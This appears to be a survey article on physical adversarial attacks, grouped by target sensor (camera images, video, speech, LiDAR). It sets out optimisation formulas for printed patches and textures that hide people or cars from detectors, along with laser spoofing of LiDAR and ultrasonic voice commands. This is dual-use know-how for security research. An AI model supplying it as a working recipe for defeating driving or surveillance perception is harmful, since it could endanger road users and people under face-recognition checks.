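# Physical adversarial attacks classified by target modality: image, video, speech and LiDAR

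## What makes an adversarial attack physical, and what does each sensor measure?

A physical adversarial attack changes something in the world, such as an object, a light, a sound or a laser pulse, so that a machine-learning system reading a sensor makes an error the attacker wants. Researchers have put stickers on a stop sign that made a classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. They have also fired lasers at the LiDAR sensors of self-driving systems, which measure distance with laser light, to add false points to their scans. These attacks matter most where software acts on sensor data without a person checking it, as in driving, face recognition and voice assistants. One way to classify them is by target modality, the kind of sensor data the attacked model reads: single images, video, speech or three-dimensional LiDAR point clouds.

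Every physical adversarial attack uses an adversarial example, a term with more than one definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses a narrower definition that is closer to common usage, under which an adversarial example resembles an original sample, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The narrower sense goes back to work in 2013 by Szegedy and colleagues, who changed an image classifier's answers by altering the pixels of photographs too slightly for people to notice. The broad definition is more useful for physical attacks. It covers a wig worn to get past a face-recognition check, even though there is no original photograph from which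 to measure a distance.

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the recorded data directly. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $y^*$, the standard method seeks an altered image $x'$ that maximizes $\log P(y^* \mid x')$, the model's log-probability for the wrong label, while keeping $\lVert x'-x\rVert_p$, a measure of how much the pixel values have changed, below a small limit $\varepsilon$. An attacker who knows the model can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) points out that this assumes an attacker who already controls the camera or the data pipeline behind it. A physical attacker can change only what is in front of the camera. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) defines digital attacks as those that act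 on pixels after imaging, and physical attacks as those that change the object before imaging or disturb the imaging itself, for instance with a transparent film in front of the lens.

### From the pattern to the model

Between the attacker's computer and the model lies a path on which a pattern can lose its effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, compress that path into one formula:

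$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta),\, c)$$

Here $x$ is the data the sensor would deliver without the attack, and $\delta$ is the pattern the attacker computes. $M$ stands for making, which turns the numbers in $\delta$ into a printed sticker, a sound from a loudspeaker or a burst of light. $R$ stands for re-sensing, in which a sensor turns the sticker, sound or light back into numbers. The conditions at that moment are $c$, one draw from an unlimited set. Wang and colleagues call the two steps "manufacturing" and "re-sampling". The attack works if the model's output for $x_{adv}$ differs from the true label. Without $M$ and $R$, only $x + \delta$ remains, which is the digital attack.

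*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) examines the stop sign case in detail. The attacker first optimises $\delta$ against the model on a computer, confining it to the surface of the sign because the background changes as the car moves and is outside the attacker's control. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen and gets some of the others slightly wrong, so $M(\delta)$ already differs from $\delta$ after printing. The optimisation therefore includes a penalty for unprintable colours. On the road, the distance and angle to the camera vary continuously, as do the light, the weather and the dirt on the sign or the lens. The camera's limited resolution and noise also blur or drop part of the pattern. Software then crops and resizes the picture before the classifier receives it, so only the part of the pattern that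 survives all these steps can influence the classification.

The plus sign is almost literal for speech because sounds add up in air, with the echo pattern of the room (its room impulse response) as part of $R$. It is looser for stickers and LiDAR, because a sticker replaces the light that the surface under it would have reflected, and an attack on LiDAR can remove points as well as add them. The formula is still useful for separating the losses. For example, a better printer improves $M$ but doesn't reduce the losses caused by fog.

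### Why a limit on pixel change stops being useful

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made an early measurement of the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working once printed and photographed. They computed attacks on the image classifier Inception v3 without allowing for the camera's effects, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light. The destruction rate was 12.5% for a one-step method that could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. It was 90.3% for a method that took many small steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability and could change each pixel value by up to 4.

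Choosing images on which the digital attack had worked with high confidence did not make the finer methods more robust to being photographed. For one of them, at a limit of 16, the destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such attacks reach high confidence by subtly adjusting pixels in relation to one another, and that these adjustments are lost when the image is photographed. If so, designing a digital attack to produce a confident error with a small change makes it less likely to work in a photograph.

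In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed printed stop signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For a many-step attack on YOLO, an object detector (software that locates and labels the objects in a picture), the destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. They concluded that adversarial examples were no cause for worry in object detection. But a one-step attack on a road-sign classifier produced a coarser pattern, and its destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back. That result rests on only 30 signs, but it fits their view that a pattern works best at some particular distance. They left open whether anyone could build a pattern that worked at most distances.

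Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so with a method they named expectation over transformation, which optimises an attack for its average effect over many simulated physical conditions. In general form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

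Each $t$ is one simulated transformation, with its own rotation, lighting, camera noise and printing error, so it combines $M$ and $R$ for one draw of $c$. $T$ is the distribution of these transformations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The function $d$ measures how different the altered and clean objects look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ weights that difference. The average cannot be computed exactly, so the program draws a new sample of transformations at every step and follows the gradient of their mean. For a solid object, $t$ includes rendering a three-dimensional model from some viewpoint.

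Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a turtle that Inception v3 labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many angles, and a baseball that it labelled an espresso in 59 of 100. A wider range of conditions in $T$ generally requires a larger change to the object, and $T$ is only the attacker's estimate of real conditions. Eykholt and colleagues objected in the road-sign study that simulated transformations can miss subtle physical effects, and they added real photographs of signs at different distances and angles. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still gives expectation over transformation as the means of making an attack withstand changes of angle and viewpoint.

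So a change has to be large enough for a camera to pick up, which rules out the tight limit $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues instead limit how unnatural the result looks to people, so the pattern may be perceptible but not conspicuous. The stop-sign stickers, for example, imitate graffiti. This limit is closer to what an attacker cares about but much harder to define precisely, since Wang and colleagues use a symbol for the measure of naturalness without specifying how to compute it.

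Gilmer and colleagues question whether the attacker needs to hide the change at all. Their example is someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The attacker can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to get through. Real attacks reported by NIST support this view. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people wearing masks, using deepfakes or holding up pictures of someone else. A limit on pixel change is still useful for comparing models on a computer, but it constrains hardly any of these attackers.

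### What the sensors record

A camera measures how much light reaches each of its pixels during an exposure, usually in three colour channels. The resulting image is a grid of width by height by three values, commonly whole numbers from 0 to 255. It does not record depth, so a small sign nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies on attacks against self-driving perception, notes that cameras are cheap and capture fine detail but perform poorly in low light.

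Video is a sequence of such grids. Each frame has its own distance, angle and light, and therefore its own $c$, and software often links the frames. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) examined Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system in which a tracker combines successive results to estimate each obstacle's speed and turning rate. An attack on such a system may have to work across many frames.

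A microphone measures changes in air pressure at one point. Electronics convert the pressure to a voltage and sample it at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second for speech recognition, which is enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The output is a single sequence of numbers with no spatial coordinates. It records the sum of all the sound reaching the microphone, including the person's voice, the attacker's loudspeaker, the echoes of both and background noise. A single microphone does not directly measure the direction any of these sounds came from.

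NASA defines passive sensors as instruments that detect energy that objects emit or reflect, and active sensors as instruments that send out a pulse and measure what returns. Microphones and most cameras are passive, while LiDAR is always active. Natural Resources Canada's *Passive vs. Active Sensing* explains that a camera is passive in sunshine but active when it uses a flash.

The most popular kind of LiDAR, according to Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, emits an infrared laser pulse lasting on the order of nanoseconds and clocks the echo. Light travels at speed $c$ (the usual symbol, which has nothing to do with the conditions $c$ above). In the time $\Delta t$ between pulse and echo it covers a path of length $c\,\Delta t$. That path runs to the object and back, so it equals twice the distance $d$, and

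$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

The exact formula also divides by the refractive index of the medium, as *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) does, but in air that is practically 1. An object 30 metres away returns its echo after 200 nanoseconds. A clock error of 10 nanoseconds shifts the point by 1.5 metres, because light travels 3 metres in that time and the distance to the object is half the round trip.

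The LiDAR repeats this measurement in many directions. It calculates each point's three coordinates from the direction of the pulse and the distance, which it gets from the time the echo takes to return. A timing error alone therefore moves a point only along the beam. One scan produces a point cloud, which Cao and colleagues write as a table where each row contains a point's three coordinates and the intensity of the return. NIST classifies LiDAR under images, along with radar and infrared imaging, but LiDAR data differ from other images because the coordinates are positions in space and a direction with no echo has no row in the table.

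In the LiDAR design that Guo describes as the industry's mainstream, the receiver accepts an echo when the incoming signal crosses a voltage threshold, and a circuit records the time of the crossing. Guo sets the threshold at five times the noise level, so that background light such as sunlight triggers it in fewer than three comparisons out of ten million. A threshold alone cannot distinguish the LiDAR's own echo from a sufficiently strong pulse sent by somebody else. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker exploits this by firing laser light at the sensor so that it records false distances. A less common type, frequency-modulated LiDAR, sweeps the frequency of a continuous laser and calculates the delay from the difference in frequency between outgoing and returning light. Guo writes that background light and other non-coherent interference do not affect it.

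### What the attacker knows and wants

An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's inner workings, such as its architecture and parameters, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about them, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range between. Expectation over transformation, as written above, needs white-box access because it follows the model's gradient. Cao and colleagues also assume white-box access, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software.

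An attacker without access to the target model can optimise against a substitute and hope that the result transfers. Eykholt and colleagues, in their detector study, tried this with a printed poster covering a stop sign. YOLO v2, the detector they had optimised against, missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, which had played no part in the optimisation, missed it in 85.9% indoors and 40.2% outdoors. The attack was thus as effective on the unfamiliar model indoors, but lost nearly half its effect outdoors. This suggests that the difficulties of an unfamiliar model and outdoor conditions compound, though this is one experiment with one sign.

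With an active sensor, it also matters whether the attacker knows when the sensor will emit its next pulse. An attacker can know a LiDAR's detection software completely without knowing anything about its pulse timing, or the reverse. "White-box" is therefore ambiguous for LiDAR unless the writer specifies whether it refers to the model or to the sensor's timing.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. In speech recognition, that answer is typically a particular false transcript. The attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, depends on which aim is scored. The classifier labeled Athalye and colleagues' turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and gave another wrong label in 16, so the same object has a success rate of 82% as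 a targeted attack and 98% as an untargeted one.

Object detectors decide whether something is there as well as what it is, so an attacker can also hide a real object or create a false one. Eykholt and colleagues call these disappearance and creation attacks; *NaturalAE* (2020), a paper on less noticeable attacks against detectors, uses "hiding" and "appearing". YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, the attacker lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes until every box is below the detection threshold. To create one, the attacker needs only one box above the threshold. Creation was still not easier to demonstrate, and Eykholt and colleagues called their creation results preliminary. A car may hit an obstacle it fails to detect, and it may brake for a false obstacle in an empty lane hard enough to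 injure its passengers or cause a collision from behind.

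## How are physical attacks classified, and where does the target modality fit?

Physical attacks have no standard classification. Researchers have sorted them by how the attacker makes the pattern, what carries the pattern, the attacked model's task, the sensor and the technique. Each scheme groups attacks that another separates, and some have no category for a whole class of sensors.

### Schemes based on process, task and technique

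Wang and colleagues classify attacks by the two steps in their formula, making and re-sensing. Under making, they divide attacks into touchable ones, such as printed patches, T-shirts and 3D-printed shapes, and untouchable ones, which consist of light. Under re-sensing, they separate studies of losses caused by the environment, such as weather or echoes, from studies of losses caused by the sensor, such as a change of viewing angle. This classification is a good guide to the engineering problem that each of more than 100 studies tried to solve, but its categories overlap. Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed objects appear under making, as touchable attacks, and again under re-sensing, because expectation over transformation is a way to handle changes of viewpoint. Speech fits poorly because the untouchable category includes only light, even though sound is also untouchable. Wang and colleagues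 discuss speech under re-sensing because of room echoes.

Wei and colleagues classify attacks on computer vision by task, form and method. The tasks are face recognition, driving, surveillance, remote sensing (pictures taken from drones and satellites) and embodied agents, which are AI systems that move and act in a real or simulated space. The forms are patches, optical attacks and 3D-printed objects, and the methods depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. Because the scheme starts from what a system is for, the kind of sensor data appears only among the sub-tasks. LiDAR is one of six sub-tasks of driving, alongside others such as reading traffic signs, and recognising actions in video is a sub-task of surveillance. This suits someone who has to secure a particular product, but it is less useful for explaining why an attack works, since a laser aimed at a LiDAR and a sticker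 on a sign have little in common except that both can affect a car.

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Hui Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) first classifies attacks by "adversarial medium", the thing that carries the pattern. Its main table lists ten media, including stickers, clothing, eyeglasses, makeup and light. Hui Wei and colleagues also note that an attacker can act on the object, on the camera or on the space between them. Although they wrote this about cameras, it applies to any sensor, unlike a list that includes eyeglasses and makeup. An earlier scheme, in *Adversarial examples: attacks and defenses in the physical world* (Ren, Huang and Yan, 2021), compares attacks on speech recognition and on two tasks that share a sensor, image classification and object detection.

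LiDAR attacks have their own classifications. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) covers 19 physical attacks and divides them mainly into laser spoofing and attacks with physical objects. It distinguishes four goals: adding a false object, removing a real one, moving one, and mislabeling one. It also separates what the attacker knows about the surroundings, such as the target object's rough location, from what the attacker knows about the model.

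Takami Sato and colleagues classify LiDAR spoofing by technique. One basic distinction is whether the attacker times the laser to the LiDAR's pulses. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) is synchronised, because the attacker positions each false point by changing the delay before the laser fires. High-frequency removal works without such timing. The attacker fires pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR does, so nearly every LiDAR pulse picks up several false returns and the scan turns into something close to random noise (*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, 2026). Classifying by sensor alone would put both attacks in one class, although they make very different demands on the attacker.

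### How NIST treats data modality

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning in general, and sensors are a much smaller part of it. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of machine-learning system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* describes the taxonomy as built around predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text or images. A sticker on a sign, a false LiDAR point and a hidden voice command would normally all count as evasion, the taxonomy's term for an attack that misleads a trained model through its input.

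NIST's 2025 edition still sorts data by type, with LiDAR under images, but the type of data is not one of the main levels of its hierarchy. For physical attacks, this leaves out a good deal, because what the attacker has to make and how much of it will reach the model depend on the sensor. The previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) lists "data modality" as a keyword and the 2025 edition does not, but this is weak evidence of a change in content.

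### Schemes based on the sensor

Three reviews do begin with the sensor, but they disagree about which sensors to include. Khan and colleagues' review of 48 driving studies covers cameras, LiDAR, radar and GPS, but not microphones. It lists sound as an attack medium only because an attacker can direct it at a camera to blur the image. The target modality may therefore differ from the kind of energy the attacker uses.

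*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reviews 71 papers on self-driving cars, drones and automated factory vehicles. It includes microphones because someone who can imitate a voice command can give a vehicle a false destination. The paper divides the attacks on each sensor by technique. LiDAR attacks involve projecting a laser, manipulating an object's shape or placing objects, while microphone attacks use inaudible voice or injected audio. The paper also traces how false data from each sensor could spread through a vehicle's software, and identifies 103 possible attacks. Earlier researchers had carried out only 26 of them, so a classification can also show which attacks have not yet been studied.

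Xu and colleagues exclude jamming because, they argue, it blocks data crudely, gives the attacker little control and is easy to notice. This boundary is hard to maintain for LiDAR. High-frequency removal is a form of jamming, yet it can make a detector miss a pedestrian, as a more precise hiding attack is meant to do.

The most recent of the three, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), surveys the safety of robots, vehicles and other systems that act in the world, and draws on general research about vision and language models. It classifies attacks on perception as visual, auditory, spatial, motion or cross-modal. Spatial perception covers three-dimensional understanding, including depth estimation, and motion perception covers GPS and the inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. The survey discusses spoofing and jamming within each modality rather than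 in a separate chapter.

The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Sorts attacks by | Sensors covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Making and re-sensing | Cameras (including some video), microphones, LiDAR, infrared and X-ray imagers |
| Wei and colleagues | Task, form and method | Cameras (including some video), infrared cameras, LiDAR |
| Hui Wei and colleagues | Medium and task | Cameras, including infrared |
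| Guesmi and Shafique | Laser or object, and goal | LiDAR, alone or combined with cameras |
| Sato and colleagues | Spoofing technique | LiDAR |
| Khan and colleagues | Sensor and six further dimensions | Cameras, LiDAR, radar, GPS |
| Xu and colleagues | Sensor and technique | Cameras, LiDAR, microphones, GPS, inertial sensors, ultrasonic sensors, radar |
| Li and colleagues | Sensing modality | Cameras, microphones, three-dimensional sensing, inertial sensors, GPS |

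### What the review of 48 driving studies counted

Khan and colleagues started with 124 candidate papers and kept 48, published between 2019 and 2025. Their table lists 17 studies on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, 7 on radar and 7 on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of a system's surroundings. Besides the sensor, they recorded the stage at which the attack interferes, its goal, the attacker's knowledge, the attack surface, the test environment and whether the study proposed fusion as a defence.

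In 41 of the 48 studies, the attack acts on sensor input. In seven it acts on the processing that follows, and in six on fusion, so some studies count at more than one stage. The figure of 41 is a little less striking because Khan and colleagues searched for terms such as "LiDAR spoofing", "camera spoofing" and "sensor security", which favour attacks on input. Only 15 of the 48 papers include real-world tests. Many of the others used recorded data or a simulator, so they show only that an attack would succeed if someone could carry it out.

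Khan and colleagues identify 20 attack methods and group them by medium (patches, three-dimensional objects and signal spoofers). They count two methods as distinct if the methods differ in medium, in physical principle or in the part of the software they target. A coarser rule would give fewer methods, and Khan and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

Khan and colleagues also sort the methods into six classes: adversarial perturbations, objects designed to fool a model, ordinary objects, data poisoning, denial of service and signal spoofing. These classes are based on different criteria. Signal spoofing is defined by the means of attack, denial of service by its effect, and data poisoning by its timing, during model training. The classes can overlap, and Khan and colleagues list one LiDAR study under both spoofing and denial of service.

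The review's main contrast between sensors is that camera attacks mostly manipulate objects in the world, while LiDAR and radar attacks interfere with the sensor. The table supports this for cameras, where 14 of 17 studies work through the physical surroundings, but only weakly for LiDAR, where 8 studies work through the surroundings and 9 through the sensor.

Khan and colleagues add that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras and that LiDAR attacks rely on white-box assumptions. But of the eleven LiDAR attacks in Wei and colleagues' table, five are black-box, four are white-box, one is both and one is in between. The two reviews chose different papers, but they may also differ because "white-box" has two meanings for LiDAR. Sun and colleagues call their attack black-box because it does not use the model's inner workings, yet they assume an attacker who can place false points in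 the sensor's data at chosen distances and angles, which takes precise control of timing.

### A grid of modality and route

Many of these overlaps disappear if one separates the target modality from the route of entry, which is how the attack gets into the data. There are three routes:

- An object attack alters or adds something the sensor observes.
- In-band signal injection sends the sensor energy of the kind and frequency it is designed to measure.
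- Out-of-band signal injection sends it energy of some other kind or frequency.

Khan and colleagues similarly divide attacks between physical surroundings and sensor, but they group both kinds of signal injection together. The difference between the two kinds matters for defence because a filter or shield may block energy the sensor doesn't use, but it cannot block a spoofing laser at the LiDAR's own wavelength without also blocking the LiDAR's echoes.

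Six attacks illustrate the grid. Eykholt and colleagues altered a stop sign with stickers, and the classifier reads one picture at a time, so this is an object attack on single images. Pony and colleagues attacked a model that recognises actions in video by making the lighting flicker with a coloured LED. The camera accurately records the altered scene, so this is an object attack on video. Yakura and colleagues optimised a sound to survive echoes and background noise when played over the air to a speech recogniser, which is in-band injection. DolphinAttack also targets speech, but it is out-of-band because it sends voice commands as ultrasound, which humans cannot hear. For LiDAR, the spoofing attack by Sun and colleagues uses laser light and is in-band, while *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference and is out-of-band.

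| Target modality | Object attack | In-band signal injection | Out-of-band signal injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | Stop-sign stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | | |
| Video | Flickering LED (Pony and colleagues) | | |
| Speech | | Sound played over the air (Yakura and colleagues) | DolphinAttack |
| LiDAR | | False points (Sun and colleagues) | *PhantomLiDAR* |

A blank cell means only that none of the six examples belongs there. Tu and colleagues, for instance, designed a shape that sits on a car's roof and hides the car from a LiDAR detector, which is an object attack on LiDAR. The cell for object attacks on speech is harder to fill, because a microphone can't record a silent object. The object would have to change a sound before it reaches the microphone, like something held in front of a speaker's mouth.

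Some placements are partly a matter of convention. A loudspeaker attack seems to fit more naturally under signal injection, because the attacker sends out the energy that reaches the microphone. The loudspeaker could also count as an object in the scene, since the microphone picks it up along with everything else in the room. Attacks that use light are easier to place by where the attacker aims it. A projector pointed at a sign changes the sign's appearance, while a lamp pointed into the lens acts on the camera.

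An infrared laser aimed at a traffic sign, which Wei and colleagues list among attacks with light, is hard to classify. The beam lands on the sign, so this is an object attack. But car cameras have filters meant to block infrared, so the attack also depends on a weakness that out-of-band injection typically exploits. The attack can go in only one column of the grid, so its description has to mention the other.

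### Objections to the four classes

Images and video come from the same sensor, and Li and colleagues put both under visual perception, but this grid gives them separate rows because the models take different inputs. A model that recognises actions reads a sequence of frames, so an attacker may need a pattern that changes from one frame to the next, which a printed patch cannot do. Pony and colleagues created such a pattern by shifting the colour of each whole frame uniformly. For a clip of $T$ frames, the pattern is a table of $T \times 3$ numbers, with one number each for red, green and blue in every frame. The attacker therefore chooses only 270 numbers for a 90-frame clip, far fewer than the pixel values in a single ordinary photograph.

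Whether an attack belongs under image or video therefore depends on the model, not on how the researchers recorded their test. Eykholt and colleagues tested their stop-sign poster on video, but the detector handled each frame separately, so the poster is an attack on single images. If a tracker combines the detections over time, an attack on the tracker belongs under video. This classification is workable, but it means that the same object in front of the same camera can belong to either class.

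A more basic complaint is that the names refer to different kinds of things. An image is a data format, speech is something people produce, and LiDAR is a device. Strictly parallel names would be images, image sequences, sound recordings and point clouds. But "sound recordings" would also cover systems that identify music or listen for breaking glass, and "point clouds" would cover some radar data. The familiar names are narrower and match the attacks that researchers have studied most, though they have to be read a little broadly. "Speech", for example, has to include systems that recognise who is speaking, since these work in nearly the same way as systems that transcribe words.

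The most serious objection is that some sensors have no row. Seven of the 48 driving studies are about radar alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests attacks on the radar alone and on the camera alone to see how each affects the combined system. Radar cannot share a row with LiDAR because car radar sends out radio waves of varying frequency, while most LiDAR sends pulses of light. Radar also measures an object's speed directly, as well as its distance, so an attacker can give a car a false speed for the vehicle ahead.

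Attacks on thermal cameras have also been studied separately. *AirflowAttack* (2026), a study of models that interpret infrared images, lists earlier attacks that used heat sources, infrared patches and wearable hot or cold blocks. These attacks are easier to fit into the classification because a thermal camera still produces a grid of pixels. Much of what holds for single images also applies to them, but the attacker has to control temperature or heat emission instead of printed colour.

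### The case for keeping the four classes

The argument for classifying attacks by these four modalities is that each changes the attacker's problem in ways that the other schemes tend to hide. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020; ASR stands for automatic speech recognition) makes this case for audio. Image classifiers mostly take raw pixels as input, whereas the speech systems the paper reviews first cut a recording into overlapping pieces, usually 20 milliseconds long, and convert each piece into a few features with formulas that imitate human hearing. An attacker can exploit differences between those formulas and what people hear without knowing much about the model. The model then links each moment to earlier ones, so the attacker has to consider the whole recording at once.

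Abdullah and colleagues also found that gradient-optimised attacks almost never transferred between speech systems, even between two copies of one system trained separately on the same data, with the same settings and the same random starting point. Many attacks on images, however, rely on transfer. The result describes the systems of 2020 and may not hold for later ones, but it shows that findings about images did not always carry over to speech at that time.

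Khan and colleagues observe that attacks on cameras lead to errors in what an object is, attacks on LiDAR to errors in its geometry, and attacks on radar to errors in how it moves. A classification by medium would obscure this difference, because it would group a laser that dazzles a camera with a laser that adds false points to a LiDAR scan. A classification by task would also obscure it, since both lasers might cause a car to miss the same pedestrian.

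Four modalities will not suit every purpose. Someone assessing a whole vehicle would also need at least radar, GPS and inertial sensors, which can be added to the grid as further rows. In a radar row, the foil-wrapped objects that Khan and colleagues describe would be object attacks, and forged radar signals would be in-band injection.

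## How do printed patterns and projected light fool models that read single images?

Models that read single images include image classifiers, face-recognition systems, object detectors and vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Most physical attacks on them are object attacks, in which the attacker puts a printed pattern in the scene or casts light on something already there. The attacker usually computes the pattern beforehand by solving an optimisation problem in which only part of the picture may change.

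### The optimisation problem

The attacker first chooses a mask $m$, a grid the size of the picture with 1 wherever the pattern will appear and 0 everywhere else. The altered picture is then

$$x_{adv} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t(\delta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the original picture $x$ is unchanged outside the mask. Inside the mask, it is replaced by $t(\delta)$, the pattern after one simulated draw of rotation, lighting and noise. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for the paintwork of a whole car. Its $t$ is a renderer, a program that draws the car from a given viewpoint in a given light. The gradient for the paint can be computed only if the renderer is differentiable, which means that it can calculate how a change at any point of the paint would change the picture.

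The attacker looks for the pattern that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L_{adv}(x_{adv})\big] + \alpha\,L_{TV}(\delta) + \beta\,L_{NPS}(\delta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of two penalties. The first term is expectation over transformation again. To make a classifier choose the label $y^*$, the attacker sets $L_{adv} = -\log P(y^*\mid x_{adv})$. To hide an object from a detector, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, use

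$$L_{adv} = \max(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n)$$

Here $p_i$ is the detector's probability that there is an object of any kind at the $i$-th of $n$ positions. Liu and colleagues replace the maximum with the square of $\log\sum_i \exp(S_i)$, where the $S_i$ are the scores of all boxes that overlap the car by more than a set amount. Every such box contributes to the logarithm, and higher-scoring boxes contribute more. Its value lies between the highest score and the highest score plus $\log n$. Boxes of any category are included, so a car that the detector reports as a truck does not count as hidden.

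The first penalty, total variation, deals with patterns too fine for a camera to resolve:

$$L_{TV}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

It adds up the jumps in colour between neighbouring points, so it is large for speckle and small for broad areas of one colour. The other is the non-printability score. A common form of it is

$$L_{NPS}=\sum_{i,j}\min_{c\in C}\lVert \delta_{i,j}-c\rVert$$

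where $C$ is a list of colours the printer can make. Each point adds its distance from the nearest printable colour. According to Bagley and colleagues, both penalties entered the field in 2016 with a study of face recognition by Sharif and colleagues.

### From printed photographs to patches that hide people

Kurakin and colleagues printed whole photographs, so in effect their mask covered the entire picture. Sharif and colleagues confined the pattern to the frame of the wearer's glasses. The wearer could aim either to go unrecognised or to be identified as a specific other person. Wei and colleagues list the glasses attack as both white-box and black-box, because in one version the attacker improved the pattern using the target system's responses to queries.

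In the road-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers on a stop sign made the classifier output the attackers' chosen label in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. In the same year, Brown and colleagues published the adversarial patch, which is not designed for a particular object or background. They optimised it over random positions, rotations and sizes, so an attacker can print one patch and place it beside almost anything.

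In 2019, Thys and colleagues used an adversarial patch to attack person detectors. Bagley and colleagues retested the patch by pasting it into photographs of people and running YOLOv2. Average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or draws boxes in the wrong places, dropped from 100 to 25, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 92. The score started at 100 because they treated the detector's own output on the clean pictures as correct. Most later work on hiding people follows much the same procedure as Thys and colleagues.

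### Stickers, clothing, textures and light

A sticker on a sign stays flat and in place, so the attacker has fewer distortions to simulate. The sticker also doesn't need a computed pattern. One face-recognition attack that Wei and colleagues describe uses ordinary cartoon stickers and searches only for the position and rotation that confuse the system. A related attack searches for position and pattern together, which cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens.

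Because clothing creases and turns with the body, researchers add simulated creases, or a smooth mathematical bending of the pattern, to the transformations in $t$. Outside the laboratory, Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, describes shirts that the artist Simon Weckert designed to confuse person detectors. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a car, aimed at the roadside cameras of the company Flock.

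A three-dimensional texture covers the object's whole surface, so a camera sees some of it from any side. But the optimisation tends to concentrate the effect in compact areas, such as the front and rear of a car. When Liu and colleagues compared several methods in a driving simulator, most earlier methods did much worse from the side at a low angle, where more of the surface without camouflage is visible. Their own method blanks out random blocks of the texture at each optimisation step so that the attack doesn't depend on any single area. Without this blanking, the success rate fell by about six or seven percentage points.

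Attacks that use light need no printing, and the attacker can change the light or switch it off at will. Wei and colleagues mention a hat fitted with infrared LEDs and patterns cast onto a face by an ordinary projector. A projector can only add to the light already on a surface, so bright sunshine is a serious obstacle. A shadow removes light instead, and the attacker controls little beyond its shape and position. Wei and colleagues classify the shadow attack on traffic signs as a patch attack, but they put projected and reflected light in a separate category. The equipment can be very simple. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, cites a review's example of a flashlight that turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h one.

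University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that plain black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. The repetition interferes with how the software estimates depth.

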